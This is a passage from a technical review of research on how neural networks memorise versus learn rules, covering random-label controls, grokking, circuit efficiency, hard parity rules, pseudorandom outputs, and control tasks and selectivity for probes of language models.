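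Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026, *Less Data, Faster Training*) found that training on random labels can even speed up the later learning of a rule. They trained a two-layer network on a small set of randomly labelled inputs, then switched to a large set labelled by a parity rule, which depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. This network learned the rule in fewer steps than one trained on the large set from the start. They found a similar benefit in a Transformer learning modular addition.

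The first phase contained no information about the rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the relative sizes of the layers. The second layer starts with small weights, which weakens the training signal reaching the first layer, where the network has to find the relevant bits. In a small data set, chance correlations between inputs and labels make the second layer grow quickly. For a simple parity rule on $d$ input bits, the signal driving this growth is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ examples, compared with $1/d$ with the full set of possible inputs. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.03 against 0.01. The second layer grew at a similar pace with true and random labels. Choosing better initial weights or a separate learning rate for each layer reduced the advantage of small data sets.

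This mechanism differs from the one Maennel and colleagues found, because they had corrected for the size of the weights. It might also help explain the start-up phase that seems common to all of Attri and Guth's tasks, though nobody has tested this. Alignment with the inputs is a less likely explanation, because the phase was about as long for images of random pixels, which have no preferred directions.

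### Useful features under data augmentation

Networks trained on random labels can learn useful features if the training uses data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured versions. Anagnostidis and colleagues gave every copy the same random label as its original. They then removed the trained network's final layers and classified each new image using the true labels of the 20 training images that produced the most similar outputs from the remaining layers. The table shows the accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

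| Training | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| None (initial weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Training on random labels without augmentation destroyed most of the information that even an untrained network provides. When augmentation was added, the network still fit every random label, but it stored the labels only in its final layers and learned features nearly as useful as those it learned from true labels without augmentation.

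Anagnostidis and colleagues suggest that the network lacks the capacity to store endless altered copies one by one, so it has to learn that the copies of an image belong together. To test this, they gave each copy its own random label, and with enough copies the network could no longer fit them within 5,000 epochs. When the copies of an image shared a label, more copies led to better features.

Augmentation adds a simple rule to a random-output control, because a cropped or mirrored image keeps the original's label. It also makes training take far longer. In one run, neither the loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 epochs. The ratio of fit times between the control and the real task could therefore be very large, with much of it due to the extra images. It is safer to leave augmentation out of both tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main comparison, or to run both tasks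 with and without it.

### Networks that store the same labels but disagree elsewhere

If networks learn about their inputs from random labels, they might also come to share a way of answering new ones. Attri and Guth's 20 networks, which agreed on the random labels they had stored but not on new images, allow a closer look. The measure of disagreement was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{m=1}^{20} H(p_m),$$

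where $p_m$ is the set of probabilities that network $m$ gives to the ten classes, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all networks, and $H$ here stands for entropy. The second term separates disagreement from uncertainty. If every network gives "cat" and "ship" a probability of 50% each, they are all unsure and $D$ is zero. If half are certain of "cat" and the other half of "ship", $D$ is 1 bit.

At first, the networks disagreed even on the training images, and they came to agree on those only as they finished memorising. In further runs, a network's answer to a given new image depended on its initial weights and was equally likely to be any of the ten classes. Networks trained on true labels disagreed much less.

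Attri and Guth also calculated how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each picked a class independently at random. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed nearly this much. Networks trained on photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, perhaps because they had all learned similar statistics from the photographs, though unequal confidence could also reduce disagreement. Their accuracy on new images was still close to guessing. The shared learning that Maennel and colleagues describe evidently does not lead networks to give the same answers.

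When the correct outputs for new inputs are unknown, an experimenter can therefore supplement the comparison of fit times by training several networks on the real task and comparing their answers to inputs outside the training set. Strong disagreement would suggest that the answers depend on the initial weights rather than on anything in the data. Agreement would suggest that the networks learned something in common, although they could all have learned to detect blueness instead of boats.

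### Storing wrong answers with the machinery of a rule

A network trained on real outputs may store some of them differently from a network trained only on random outputs. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still added new pairs correctly.

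The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. Early in training, it gave the correct first digit for almost all of the wrongly labelled sums, although it had not been trained on those answers. It still did the calculation after memorising the wrong ones. When Du and colleagues read out the internal state one layer before the end, they found the correct first digit for about half of these sums and the memorised digit for only about a tenth. In the last layer, the memorised digit replaced the correct one almost every time.

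In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The rule is to identify the mentor and then that person's crush. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor from the network's internal state, it got worse at giving memorised wrong answers, even though it could have memorised those from the question alone. The effect on correct answers was larger. Disabling individual parts of the network also tended to weaken the memorised answers without eliminating them. They conclude that the network spreads the information for wrong answers over several tokens and intermediate results, rather than looking the answers up directly from the input.

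This meaning of "lookup" is narrower than the one behind the control, which does not depend on how the network stores its answers. The wrong answers still fit the broader meaning, because memorising one does not help the network predict the next. The networks were also small, and only a small share of the answers were wrong. If all the outputs were random, the networks would have no addition rule to build on.

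The result for the network trained on the real task matters more, because it suggests that a partly learned rule can help with storage. Becker and colleagues found similar evidence with photographs. Their extra layer could predict almost none of the random labels from the classifier's first layer, but many from its deeper layers. The features that the classifier had developed for recognising objects also made it easy to tell individual photographs apart. Suppressing the information that identified individual photographs did not always help, and it reduced accuracy on new images in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes.

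### What the control's fit time still measures

Part of the original inference still holds. Without augmentation, none of these experiments found a way to predict the random output of an input left out of training, so a network that fits the control must have stored the random outputs, even if it has also learned principal components.

Fit time may not measure storage alone, because the network may spend part of it adapting to the inputs and balancing its layers. If the real task needs the same preparation, this adds about the same number of steps to both fit times and makes their ratio smaller. The control then understates the difference, which is a fairly harmless error for someone arguing against memorisation.

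More seriously, real outputs may help a network develop features that make storage faster. Random outputs don't give this help, so the control may overestimate how long the network would need to store the real examples. The network could then fit the real task quickly by learning a few useful regularities and storing a great deal with the help of those features. The control can still provide evidence that the network didn't only store examples, but it can't show that it stored few of them.

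One way to estimate this effect is to train a network on the real task, switch to random outputs for the same inputs, and time how long it takes to fit them. Suppose a network takes 1,000 epochs to fit the random outputs from scratch but only 200 after training on the real task. The shorter time would be a more cautious baseline, but an imperfect one, because Maennel and colleagues found that earlier training can also slow a network down. The experimenter should therefore report both times.

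For binary addition, assisted storage would have to be more than 20 times as fast as ordinary storage to account for the whole difference. Maennel and colleagues found much smaller gains from a better start, although they used photographs and trained on random labels first. On photographs, random labels take only about three times as long to fit as true ones, so a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

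## Rules that are learned more slowly than memorisation, or not at all

A network may take as long to fit a real task as to fit its random-output control and still learn the rule. If it memorises the examples first, further training can replace the stored answers with a procedure, sometimes much later. Training may also never find the rule, even if the rule is short enough to write on one line.

### Grokking

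The best-known example of such a delay is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, one divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer with roughly 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' order or size.

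The network fitted nearly all of its training set within 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 updates and approached 100% only after almost a million. This delay between fitting the training data and doing well on held-out data is called *grokking*. Power and colleagues used batches of 512 for most experiments. At that batch size, the network fitted the training data in under 100 epochs, but the *generalisation time*, the number of epochs until held-out accuracy reaches a threshold, was around 100,000.

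Power and colleagues did not run a random-output control here. If the network at first only memorised the division examples, a control would probably have taken about as long to fit. An experimenter who compared only the two fit times would then have concluded that the network had memorised its examples. That would have been correct at that point in training, but the network went on to learn the rule later in the same run.

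The time a network takes to fit its training set also gives little indication of how much longer it will need to learn the rule. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible pairs. When the training set held 25–30% of the pairs, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply that time by five to eight. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates and tended to get shorter as the training set shrank. With much larger training sets, the delay between fitting the training set and learning the rule shrank, and training and held-out accuracy rose together, as they did for binary addition.

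Grokking also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

### Why a network replaces stored answers

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why a network keeps changing after it has fitted its training data. They propose that training can build two internal mechanisms, or *circuits*: a memorising circuit, which stores the training examples, and a generalising circuit, which computes the answers. Either can get every training example right, so neither has an advantage in training accuracy.

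However, training minimises a loss rather than the number of mistakes. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct one scores $m$ points more than each of the others. The loss on that example is

$$\log\left(1 + 112\,e^{-m}\right).$$

The network's top answer is correct for any positive $m$, but the loss is 0.56 at $m = 5$ and 0.005 at $m = 10$. Training therefore keeps raising the correct answer's score, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Once both circuits exist, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other lowers the total penalty. Grokking occurs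 if the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to develop.

A generalising circuit can stay the same as the training set grows, but a memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should become less efficient. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below that size and the generalising circuit above it.

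To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one of the circuits. They produced memorising networks by training on random labels, assuming that all of the parameter norm would then be used for memorisation. They produced generalising networks by training on large parts of the addition table modulo 113, and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from a known trigonometric method of adding. They then varied the weight decay, the starting weights and the number of examples, and compared networks with similar logits. The memorising networks needed larger norms as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not. Norms varied considerably between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller norms than the generalising ones.

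A random-output control can therefore provide a measurement that does not depend on training speed. If a network fits the real task no faster than the control, the experimenter can train networks on each task with several amounts of data and compare their parameter norms at similar logits. If only the control's norm keeps growing as the amount of data increases, the network trained on the real task probably does more than store its examples.

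The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table, then on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, although every training answer was still correct. The strength of weight decay barely affected the final accuracy, as the theory predicts.

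Near the critical size, networks can spend a very long time between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling held-out accuracy. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, longer than most experimenters would have waited, before it reached 100%.

The critical size for a given task depends on what the network has already learned. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached 70% held-out accuracy, but networks that had already learned the full table kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Huang and colleagues found that the critical size also depends on the size of the network. A network with a width of 64 learned modular addition almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a width of 32 needed 4,000. A network with a width of 8 could not store 3,000 examples. In some runs it memorised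 part of the training set, then learned part of the rule, which raised its accuracy on both training and held-out examples.

The theory relies on weight decay, but the million-update run on division used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly. They don't explain why generalising circuits develop slowly, so the theory can predict which solution a network should eventually reach, but not how long that will take.

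### How network size reverses the order

Song and Ye compared the time needed to memorise random data with the time needed to learn modular division. They used the ten primes from 97 to 139, with half of all pairs in the training set. On the random data, they trained two-layer Transformers of 44 widths, ten times for each width and prime, and recorded the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy. For division, they recorded the number of epochs needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy.

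The time to memorise random data depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction $f$. Song and Ye summarise the measurements with

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.068\,e^{11.109 f}.$$

This gives about 37 epochs at $f = 0.1$, 111 at 0.2, 338 at 0.3 and 1,030 at 0.4. The time roughly triples each time $f$ rises by 0.1, which is a tenth of the network's capacity.

For the prime 113, for example, the training set has 6,328 examples and requires about 43,300 bits. A network of width 64 has 146,000 weights and can store an estimated 115,000 bits, so $f$ is 0.378 and the formula gives about 800 epochs. A network of width 216 has 1.54 million weights, so $f$ is 0.036 and the formula gives 18 epochs. Both epoch counts are close to the averages Song and Ye measured at these sizes.

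The formula is less reliable for networks that are nearly too small. It omits the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that did not finish. The two runs that finished only under the higher epoch limit, at $f = 0.486$, took about four times as long as the formula gives. Song and Ye also fitted the same kind of curve to a range that excludes the networks with the most spare capacity, and got $2.94\,e^{15.5f}$. At $f = 0.1$, outside that range, this second curve would give 14 epochs instead of 37. The constants are therefore much less certain than the steep rise in training time.

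Generalisation time fell more gradually as the networks grew. For a prime $p$ and a network with $P$ weights, Song and Ye found

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02 \times 10^{8} \; p^{-0.452} \, P^{-1.11}.$$

The network with 146,000 weights should therefore learn division modulo 113 in roughly 175 epochs, well before it could memorise an equal amount of random data. For some primes, the smallest networks that learned division had slightly too few weights to store the training outputs, so networks of that size could not fully fit a random-output control.

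Doubling the number of weights roughly halves the generalisation time. In small networks, it shortens the memorisation time far more, so the two times eventually meet. With the second memorisation formula and the prime 113, they meet at about 240,000 weights, where both are around 100 epochs. In larger networks, memorisation is faster, even though the rule and the training set are the same.

Larger networks still learned the rule. Song and Ye ran 17,360 division runs across a wider range of primes. In 13,407 of them, the network reached 99% accuracy on the training set before it reached 98% on held-out examples. Only one run fitted its training set but had not reached 98% on held-out examples when training stopped. On this task, fitting the training data first did not indicate that a network would fail to learn the rule.

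### How well the two times predict grokking

Song and Ye tested whether the network size at which the two times meet predicts the size at which grokking begins. They defined the latter as the size of the smallest network in which all ten runs fitted the training set before they generalised. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the same order. But grokking began in networks with about 32% fewer weights than predicted.

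A likely reason is that a partly learned rule helps a network fit real outputs but not random ones. For the prime 113, all ten networks with a width of 64 fitted their training sets at least three epochs before they reached 98% on held-out examples. They must therefore have fitted the training sets within roughly 175 epochs, whereas fitting random data took about 800. Storage alone is a poor explanation for such a fast fit. Comparing fit times would have suggested that the networks were learning the rule, whereas the delay between fitting and generalising might have suggested memorisation.

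So and colleagues saw a related effect in sequence alignment. When the training set was near the size at which their networks began to generalise, adding examples could reduce the number of updates needed to fit it. They suggest that even an incomplete rule accounts for many training examples, so the network has fewer to memorise.

The formulas also predicted that the two times would never meet for primes above about 168, so no network size should show grokking in every run. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The formulas therefore predicted the broad trend but not the exact limit.

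The high correlation calls for some caution because it rests on ten primes. The generalisation time and the delay are also not independent, since both come from the same held-out accuracy curves. Even a delay of a single epoch counts as grokking, which is much shorter than the delay Power and colleagues observed.

A bigger problem is that Song and Ye measured generalisation with dropout off but memorisation with dropout on, which makes random data appear several times slower to fit, especially in narrow networks. If both were measured with dropout off, the reversal would probably remain, but the times to generalise and to memorise would be equal at a smaller network size.

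The 32% offset also varied with the training settings and the operation. For modular addition, grokking began at less than half the predicted size. When Song and Ye changed the number of layers, they could locate both the predicted and the observed size in only 2 of 25 cases. They acknowledge that networks may memorise some examples while learning division, so the measured generalisation time is not a measure of rule learning alone. Nobody has yet shown that the same explanation holds beyond modular arithmetic.

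### Harder rules, unchanged memorisation time

If a network only stores its examples, the difficulty of the underlying rule should not matter. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) tested this with generative models, which produce new examples that resemble their training data. Each example was an image of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of equal size. The parity rule required every group to contain an even number of black pixels, which is harder to learn when the groups are larger.

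They recorded when more than 90% of the generated images obeyed the rule, and when more than 10% were exact copies of training images. The table shows when a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, passed the 90% threshold. The model was trained on 4,096 images.

| Pixels per group | Updates until the model follows the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | about 100,000 |
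| 6 | learned in some runs only |
| 9 or more | not learned within 1,000,000 |

The time to memorise was about the same for every group size, including those that the model never learned. It grew with the number of training images $N$ as roughly $35\,N^{1.14}$ updates, or about 95,000 updates for 1,024 images and 460,000 for 4,096. GPT-style models, which generate one pixel at a time, showed the same pattern but memorised much sooner, after about 6,700 updates with 4,096 images.

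More data can therefore give a network time to learn a harder rule. The diffusion model did not learn groups of six from 1,024 or 2,048 images, because it began to copy its training images first. With 4,096 to 16,384 images, copying started later and the model could learn the rule.

These results support the premise that a network takes about the same time to memorise any set of outputs. They also mean that a control's fit time doesn't indicate how hard the real rule is to learn. The same control would work for groups of two and groups of nine, although the model learned one rule almost immediately and never learned the other.

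However, a model may follow the rule by using stored patterns. A group of six pixels has only 32 valid patterns, and a training set of 4,096 images contains 24,576 groups, so every pattern should occur hundreds of times. The model could store the 32 patterns and combine them into new images. Wang and colleagues found that this is largely what happened. Most of the valid groups in the generated images had appeared in training, and the new images combined them in new ways.

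### Why parity is hard to find

A rule's difficulty depends on more than the number of pixels it involves. Wang and colleagues also required exactly $K$ of all 36 pixels to have one colour, and the model learned this about as quickly as parity in groups of two or three. A pixel count can start out roughly right and improve gradually. This is not possible with parity, because someone who has seen all but one pixel of a group still cannot tell whether the number of black pixels is even.

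So and colleagues measured this property in cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. For each rule, they calculated how many bits of information about the next value a perfect predictor could get from the most useful one, two or three cells. They included what it could get without seeing any cells, by knowing which value is more common.

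| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | learned quickly |
| Rule 90 (parity of the two neighbours) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | learned, but more slowly from large training sets |
| Rule 150 (parity of all three cells) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | rarely learned |

A network can start on Rule 110 by learning that 1 is the more common result, then refine its guesses, but on Rule 150 it gains nothing until it combines all three cells correctly. The networks fitted small training sets for Rule 150 but rarely generalised. Larger sets took longer to fit, and the networks could not fit the largest ones within the training budget. Although the rule can be stated in one line, the training curves look much like those of a random-output control.

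Changing the training data can make a hard rule easier to learn. For example, So and colleagues trained networks on Rule 90 with starting rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1. This imbalance makes single cells slightly informative about the output. On large training sets, these networks learned the rule in far fewer updates than networks trained on ordinary rows, even when the test used ordinary rows. A failure to learn a rule therefore depends partly on the training examples and does not show that the network is incapable of learning it.

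Power and colleagues met the same difficulty in modular arithmetic. Their networks never generalised on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even with 95% of the table in the training set, and they remark that to such a network "the data is effectively random". Another method may still find the pattern easily. For instance, if an output is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 input bits, solving a system of linear equations will usually reveal the subset from slightly more than 100 random examples. A network trained by gradient descent on the same examples may fail to learn the rule.

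### Pseudorandom outputs

Cryptographers design functions whose rule no practical method should be able to find. A *pseudorandom function* $F_k$ depends on a secret key $k$, which might be 128 random bits. Anyone with the key can calculate its outputs quickly. An efficient algorithm $D$ without the key may request outputs for inputs of its choice and then guess whether they come from $F_k$ or from a truly random function $R$. The function is pseudorandom if, for every such algorithm, the difference

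$$\left|\Pr[D \text{ guesses } F_k \text{ when given } F_k] - \Pr[D \text{ guesses } F_k \text{ when given } R]\right|$$

is negligible.

Training a network and timing how long it takes to fit the data is an efficient algorithm of this kind. Suppose $D$ requests outputs for 12,288 inputs, trains a network on them and guesses $F_k$ if training accuracy reaches 95% within 500 epochs. If $D$ guessed $F_k$ in 90% of runs with $F_k$ and 10% of runs with random outputs, it would distinguish the two, and $F_k$ would not be pseudorandom. So if $F_k$ is pseudorandom, the fit times for the real task and its control must be practically indistinguishable. By the same argument, held-out accuracy could not rise noticeably above chance.

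The outputs would still follow a rule. With eight bits per output, the training set would contain 98,304 output bits, but a short program and a 128-bit key could reproduce them all. The ratio between the two fit times can therefore be 1 even when the outputs follow a compact rule, if no feasible amount of training would uncover that rule. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

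Many common generators of pseudorandom numbers offer no such protection, and Transformers can learn to predict them. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained Transformers to continue such sequences and tested them on values of $a$ and $c$ that did not occur in training. The networks succeeded for $m$ up to $2^{32}$ when $m$ was the same throughout. They learned to factorise $m$ and to represent numbers by their digits.

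Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These generators update a hidden number with the same recurrence, then shift, combine and rotate its bits and output only some of them. Transformers learned to predict them for $m$ up to $2^{22}$. To reach 90% accuracy, a network first had to read about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$ numbers from the sequence, which is 128 for $m = 2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $m = 2^{22}$. In a simpler test, they showed a network only the highest bit of each number from a linear generator with $m = 2^{16}$. It predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

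For $m$ of $2^{20}$ or more, networks trained directly on the target sequences hardly improved in 75,000 updates. The stall disappeared when Tao and Barkeshli started from the weights of a network that had learned a smaller $m$ and initially took 1% of the training sequences from that easier task. Someone who tried only direct training might have concluded that this kind of network could not find the rule.

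The random outputs in a control usually come from a generator of this kind too. NumPy, a Python library, uses a permuted congruential generator with $m = 2^{128}$ by default. A control drawn with it technically follows a short rule (the generator and its starting value). But if the square-root relationship held at that size, a Transformer would need about $2^{63}$, or nine billion billion, consecutive numbers to predict the next one reliably. A control's training set contains far fewer, so the network has to store its outputs as if they were truly random.

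## Control tasks for probes that read a network's internal states

Fit time and held-out accuracy don't show the steps by which a network reaches its outputs. Suppose a network has learned binary addition, and an experimenter wants to know whether it computes carries. A common method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor that takes the network's internal state as input and predicts a property, such as the carry out of the second place. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

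Even if the probe gets the carry right on new sums, the network may never have computed it. This carry depends only on the two lowest bits of each number, which have 16 combinations. A probe that recovers those four bits from the internal state could have memorised the 16 answers during its own training. The probe therefore needs its own control, and random labels can provide one.

### A fixed random label for each word

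Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed such a control for language models. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. The probes read the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word into a list of numbers that also depends on the rest of the sentence. The procedure has five steps:

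1. Train a probe to predict the correct tags from ELMo's internal states for about 40,000 sentences.
2. Give every distinct word one random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags. "Dog" might become an adverb.
3. Relabel all the sentences, so that "dog" is an adverb wherever it occurs.
4. Train an identical probe on the same internal states with the random tags.
5. Test both probes on new sentences. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

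ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. A probe that does this well could also have memorised each word's usual tag, in which case its success on the real task is weak evidence that the network has learned grammar.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
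| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes tag almost equally well, but the larger ones are much better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 12.2 on the random ones. Dropout did not help, and at a rate of 0.4 it slightly lowered the selectivity of both large probes. Arpit and colleagues, however, had found it effective against memorisation in image classifiers.

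### Why the labels belong to words and not to examples

Hewitt and Liang give each word, such as "dog", one random tag that it keeps in every sentence, so what a probe learns in training carries over to new sentences. In a random-output control for fit times, by contrast, every example has its own random output, and nothing the network stores helps with new examples. Hewitt and Liang's probe has to identify the word from the network's internal state and output the tag it learned for that word. Its best possible score is the share of words in the new sentences that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

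If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, a probe of any size would stay at chance accuracy on new sentences. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, ran a four-class control of this kind, which scored about 25.3% throughout the network. They point out that the design guarantees this result and that it does not measure the probe's capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 33.2% with shuffled labels on a three-way task, against 69–91% with real labels, and concludes that the probe is not simply separating arbitrary classes. But a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would also score about a third on new examples. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, like the reshuffled run described earlier, but it can't rule out memorisation.

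*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". This description fits both designs, so readers of a probing study have to check which one it used.

Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on the real and control tasks. Comparing how long the probe takes to fit each task would probably be a poor substitute. Hewitt and Liang cut the probes' training from 100,000 updates to as few as 1,500, with little effect on selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. If the probes had learned the real tags much sooner than the random ones, stopping early should have widened the gap in accuracy.

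### Probes that compute the answer themselves

The same design works for the carry. Six of the 16 combinations of low bits produce a carry, so the experimenter can randomly assign six 1s and ten 0s to the combinations, train a second probe on these labels and test it on new sums.

However, this control only detects memorisation. A linear probe could also calculate the carry by adding the four bits, counting the higher bit of each number twice, and checking whether the total is at least 4. Most shuffled labels do not follow any weighted sum of this kind, so the probe would do worse on them. Its selectivity would be high even if the internal state were only a copy of the input.

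Kim and Kim's results on networks that forecast time series include a case like this. One property they probed for was how strongly 16 consecutive values varied, divided into four classes. At the network's first step, which only transforms the values linearly, a linear probe reached 38.9% accuracy on one data set and a non-linear probe 99.0%. The network had computed almost nothing yet, so the non-linear probe must have worked out the variance itself. Even so, if its accuracy on a random-label control had been 25%, its selectivity would have been about 74 points. Kim and Kim relied on linear probes instead, because the networks' own output layers are also linear.

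### The objection that the task is trivial

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a control task with one fixed label per word looks nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control allows it only one label. They also show that a "probe" with no learned parameters can solve the task by looking each word up in the training set and returning its label, or the most common label if the word is new. If 3% of the words in the test sentences are new and the most common label is right for 13% of those, this method scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%. Finally, they ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is a large part of learning a language.

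The best reply is that retrieval starts from the written word, while the probe starts from a list of numbers that changes with the sentence. The probe has to identify the word first, and probes differ greatly in how well they do this, as the gap between 71.2% and 92.8% shows. The task has to be trivial for anyone who can see the word, because otherwise it would test more than memory. As for credit, a network may well have stored the usual tag of each word, but if the probe could have stored it just as easily, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network did. The point about ambiguity is harder to answer, but reporting accuracy separately for words with several possible tags would help, because memorising one tag per word is not enough for those.

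Pimentel and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that there is no real distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They define probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$, the number of bits that the internal state $R$ provides about the tag $T$. Under this definition, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, so there would be no reason to prefer a small one.

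But they also prove that, if no two sentences produce the same internal states, those states contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentences themselves. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, and not about the network. They accept that a network might make information easier to extract, but say that ease of extraction is hard to define.

That concession gives selectivity a role. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, connected the two approaches by splitting a probe's average loss into three parts:

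$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{the probe's approximation error}.$$

The entropy of the tags, $H(T)$, does not depend on the network. If every layer preserves the whole sentence, $I(T;R)$ is the same for all of them. Any difference between layers must then come from the last term, which depends on how well the probe can use a layer's internal state. Selectivity is a rough test of whether a low error comes from memorised words.

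Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that this error matters in practice. They proposed replacing control tasks with *control functions*, which reduce the internal state to the word alone, and measuring how much information is lost. In theory the loss cannot be negative, but their estimate was slightly negative for part-of-speech tagging in six of eleven languages when they compared the language model BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. This happened even though each probe was the best of 50.

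### The objection that the network helps with the control

Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by resetting all of GPT-2's weights to random values. If the probe alone learned the control task, the probe's accuracy on it should have stayed the same.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
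|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method, and most of all for prompting. Prompting trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 itself produce the tag, so there is no separate probe. It ranks last on selectivity, and by this measure is the method most prone to memorising. But by the reset-network test it learns the least on its own, because its accuracy there barely exceeded the 12.58% obtained by always choosing the most common tag.

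The assumption is therefore false as Hewitt and Liang stated it, although their own results already suggested a better interpretation. Their linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% of the real tags. They suggested that the first layer's small lead on the real tags might come from word identity being easier to read there, not from a better representation of grammar. On this view, the network supplies the word's identity and the probe supplies the random tag, so control accuracy depends on both. Selectivity still shows how far accuracy on the real tags exceeds what this probe can memorise from this internal state, but it does not measure the probe alone.

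For prompting, even that division is unclear because the trained prefix influences every layer of the network. GPT-2's existing features may make the random tags easier to store, as Becker and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Results from a network with reset weights can also be ambiguous. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored higher on the random tags with an untrained network (75.7%) than with the trained one, probably because they randomised only the upper layers and kept ELMo's trained word vectors. It is safest to report the accuracies on the real task, the control task and a randomly initialised network separately, and to state which weights were random.

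### How recent studies use and replace selectivity

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied word-level controls to 25 language models. For inflection, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was between 40 and 60 percentage points. For the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked"), it was close to zero, although linear probes reached accuracies of 80 to 100% in the early layers of English models. Li and Subramani attribute those high accuracies mostly to surface correlations. But the written word almost always determines its base form, so the real task is nearly as much a word-by-word mapping as the control. Selectivity could therefore be near zero even for a network that identified every word perfectly.

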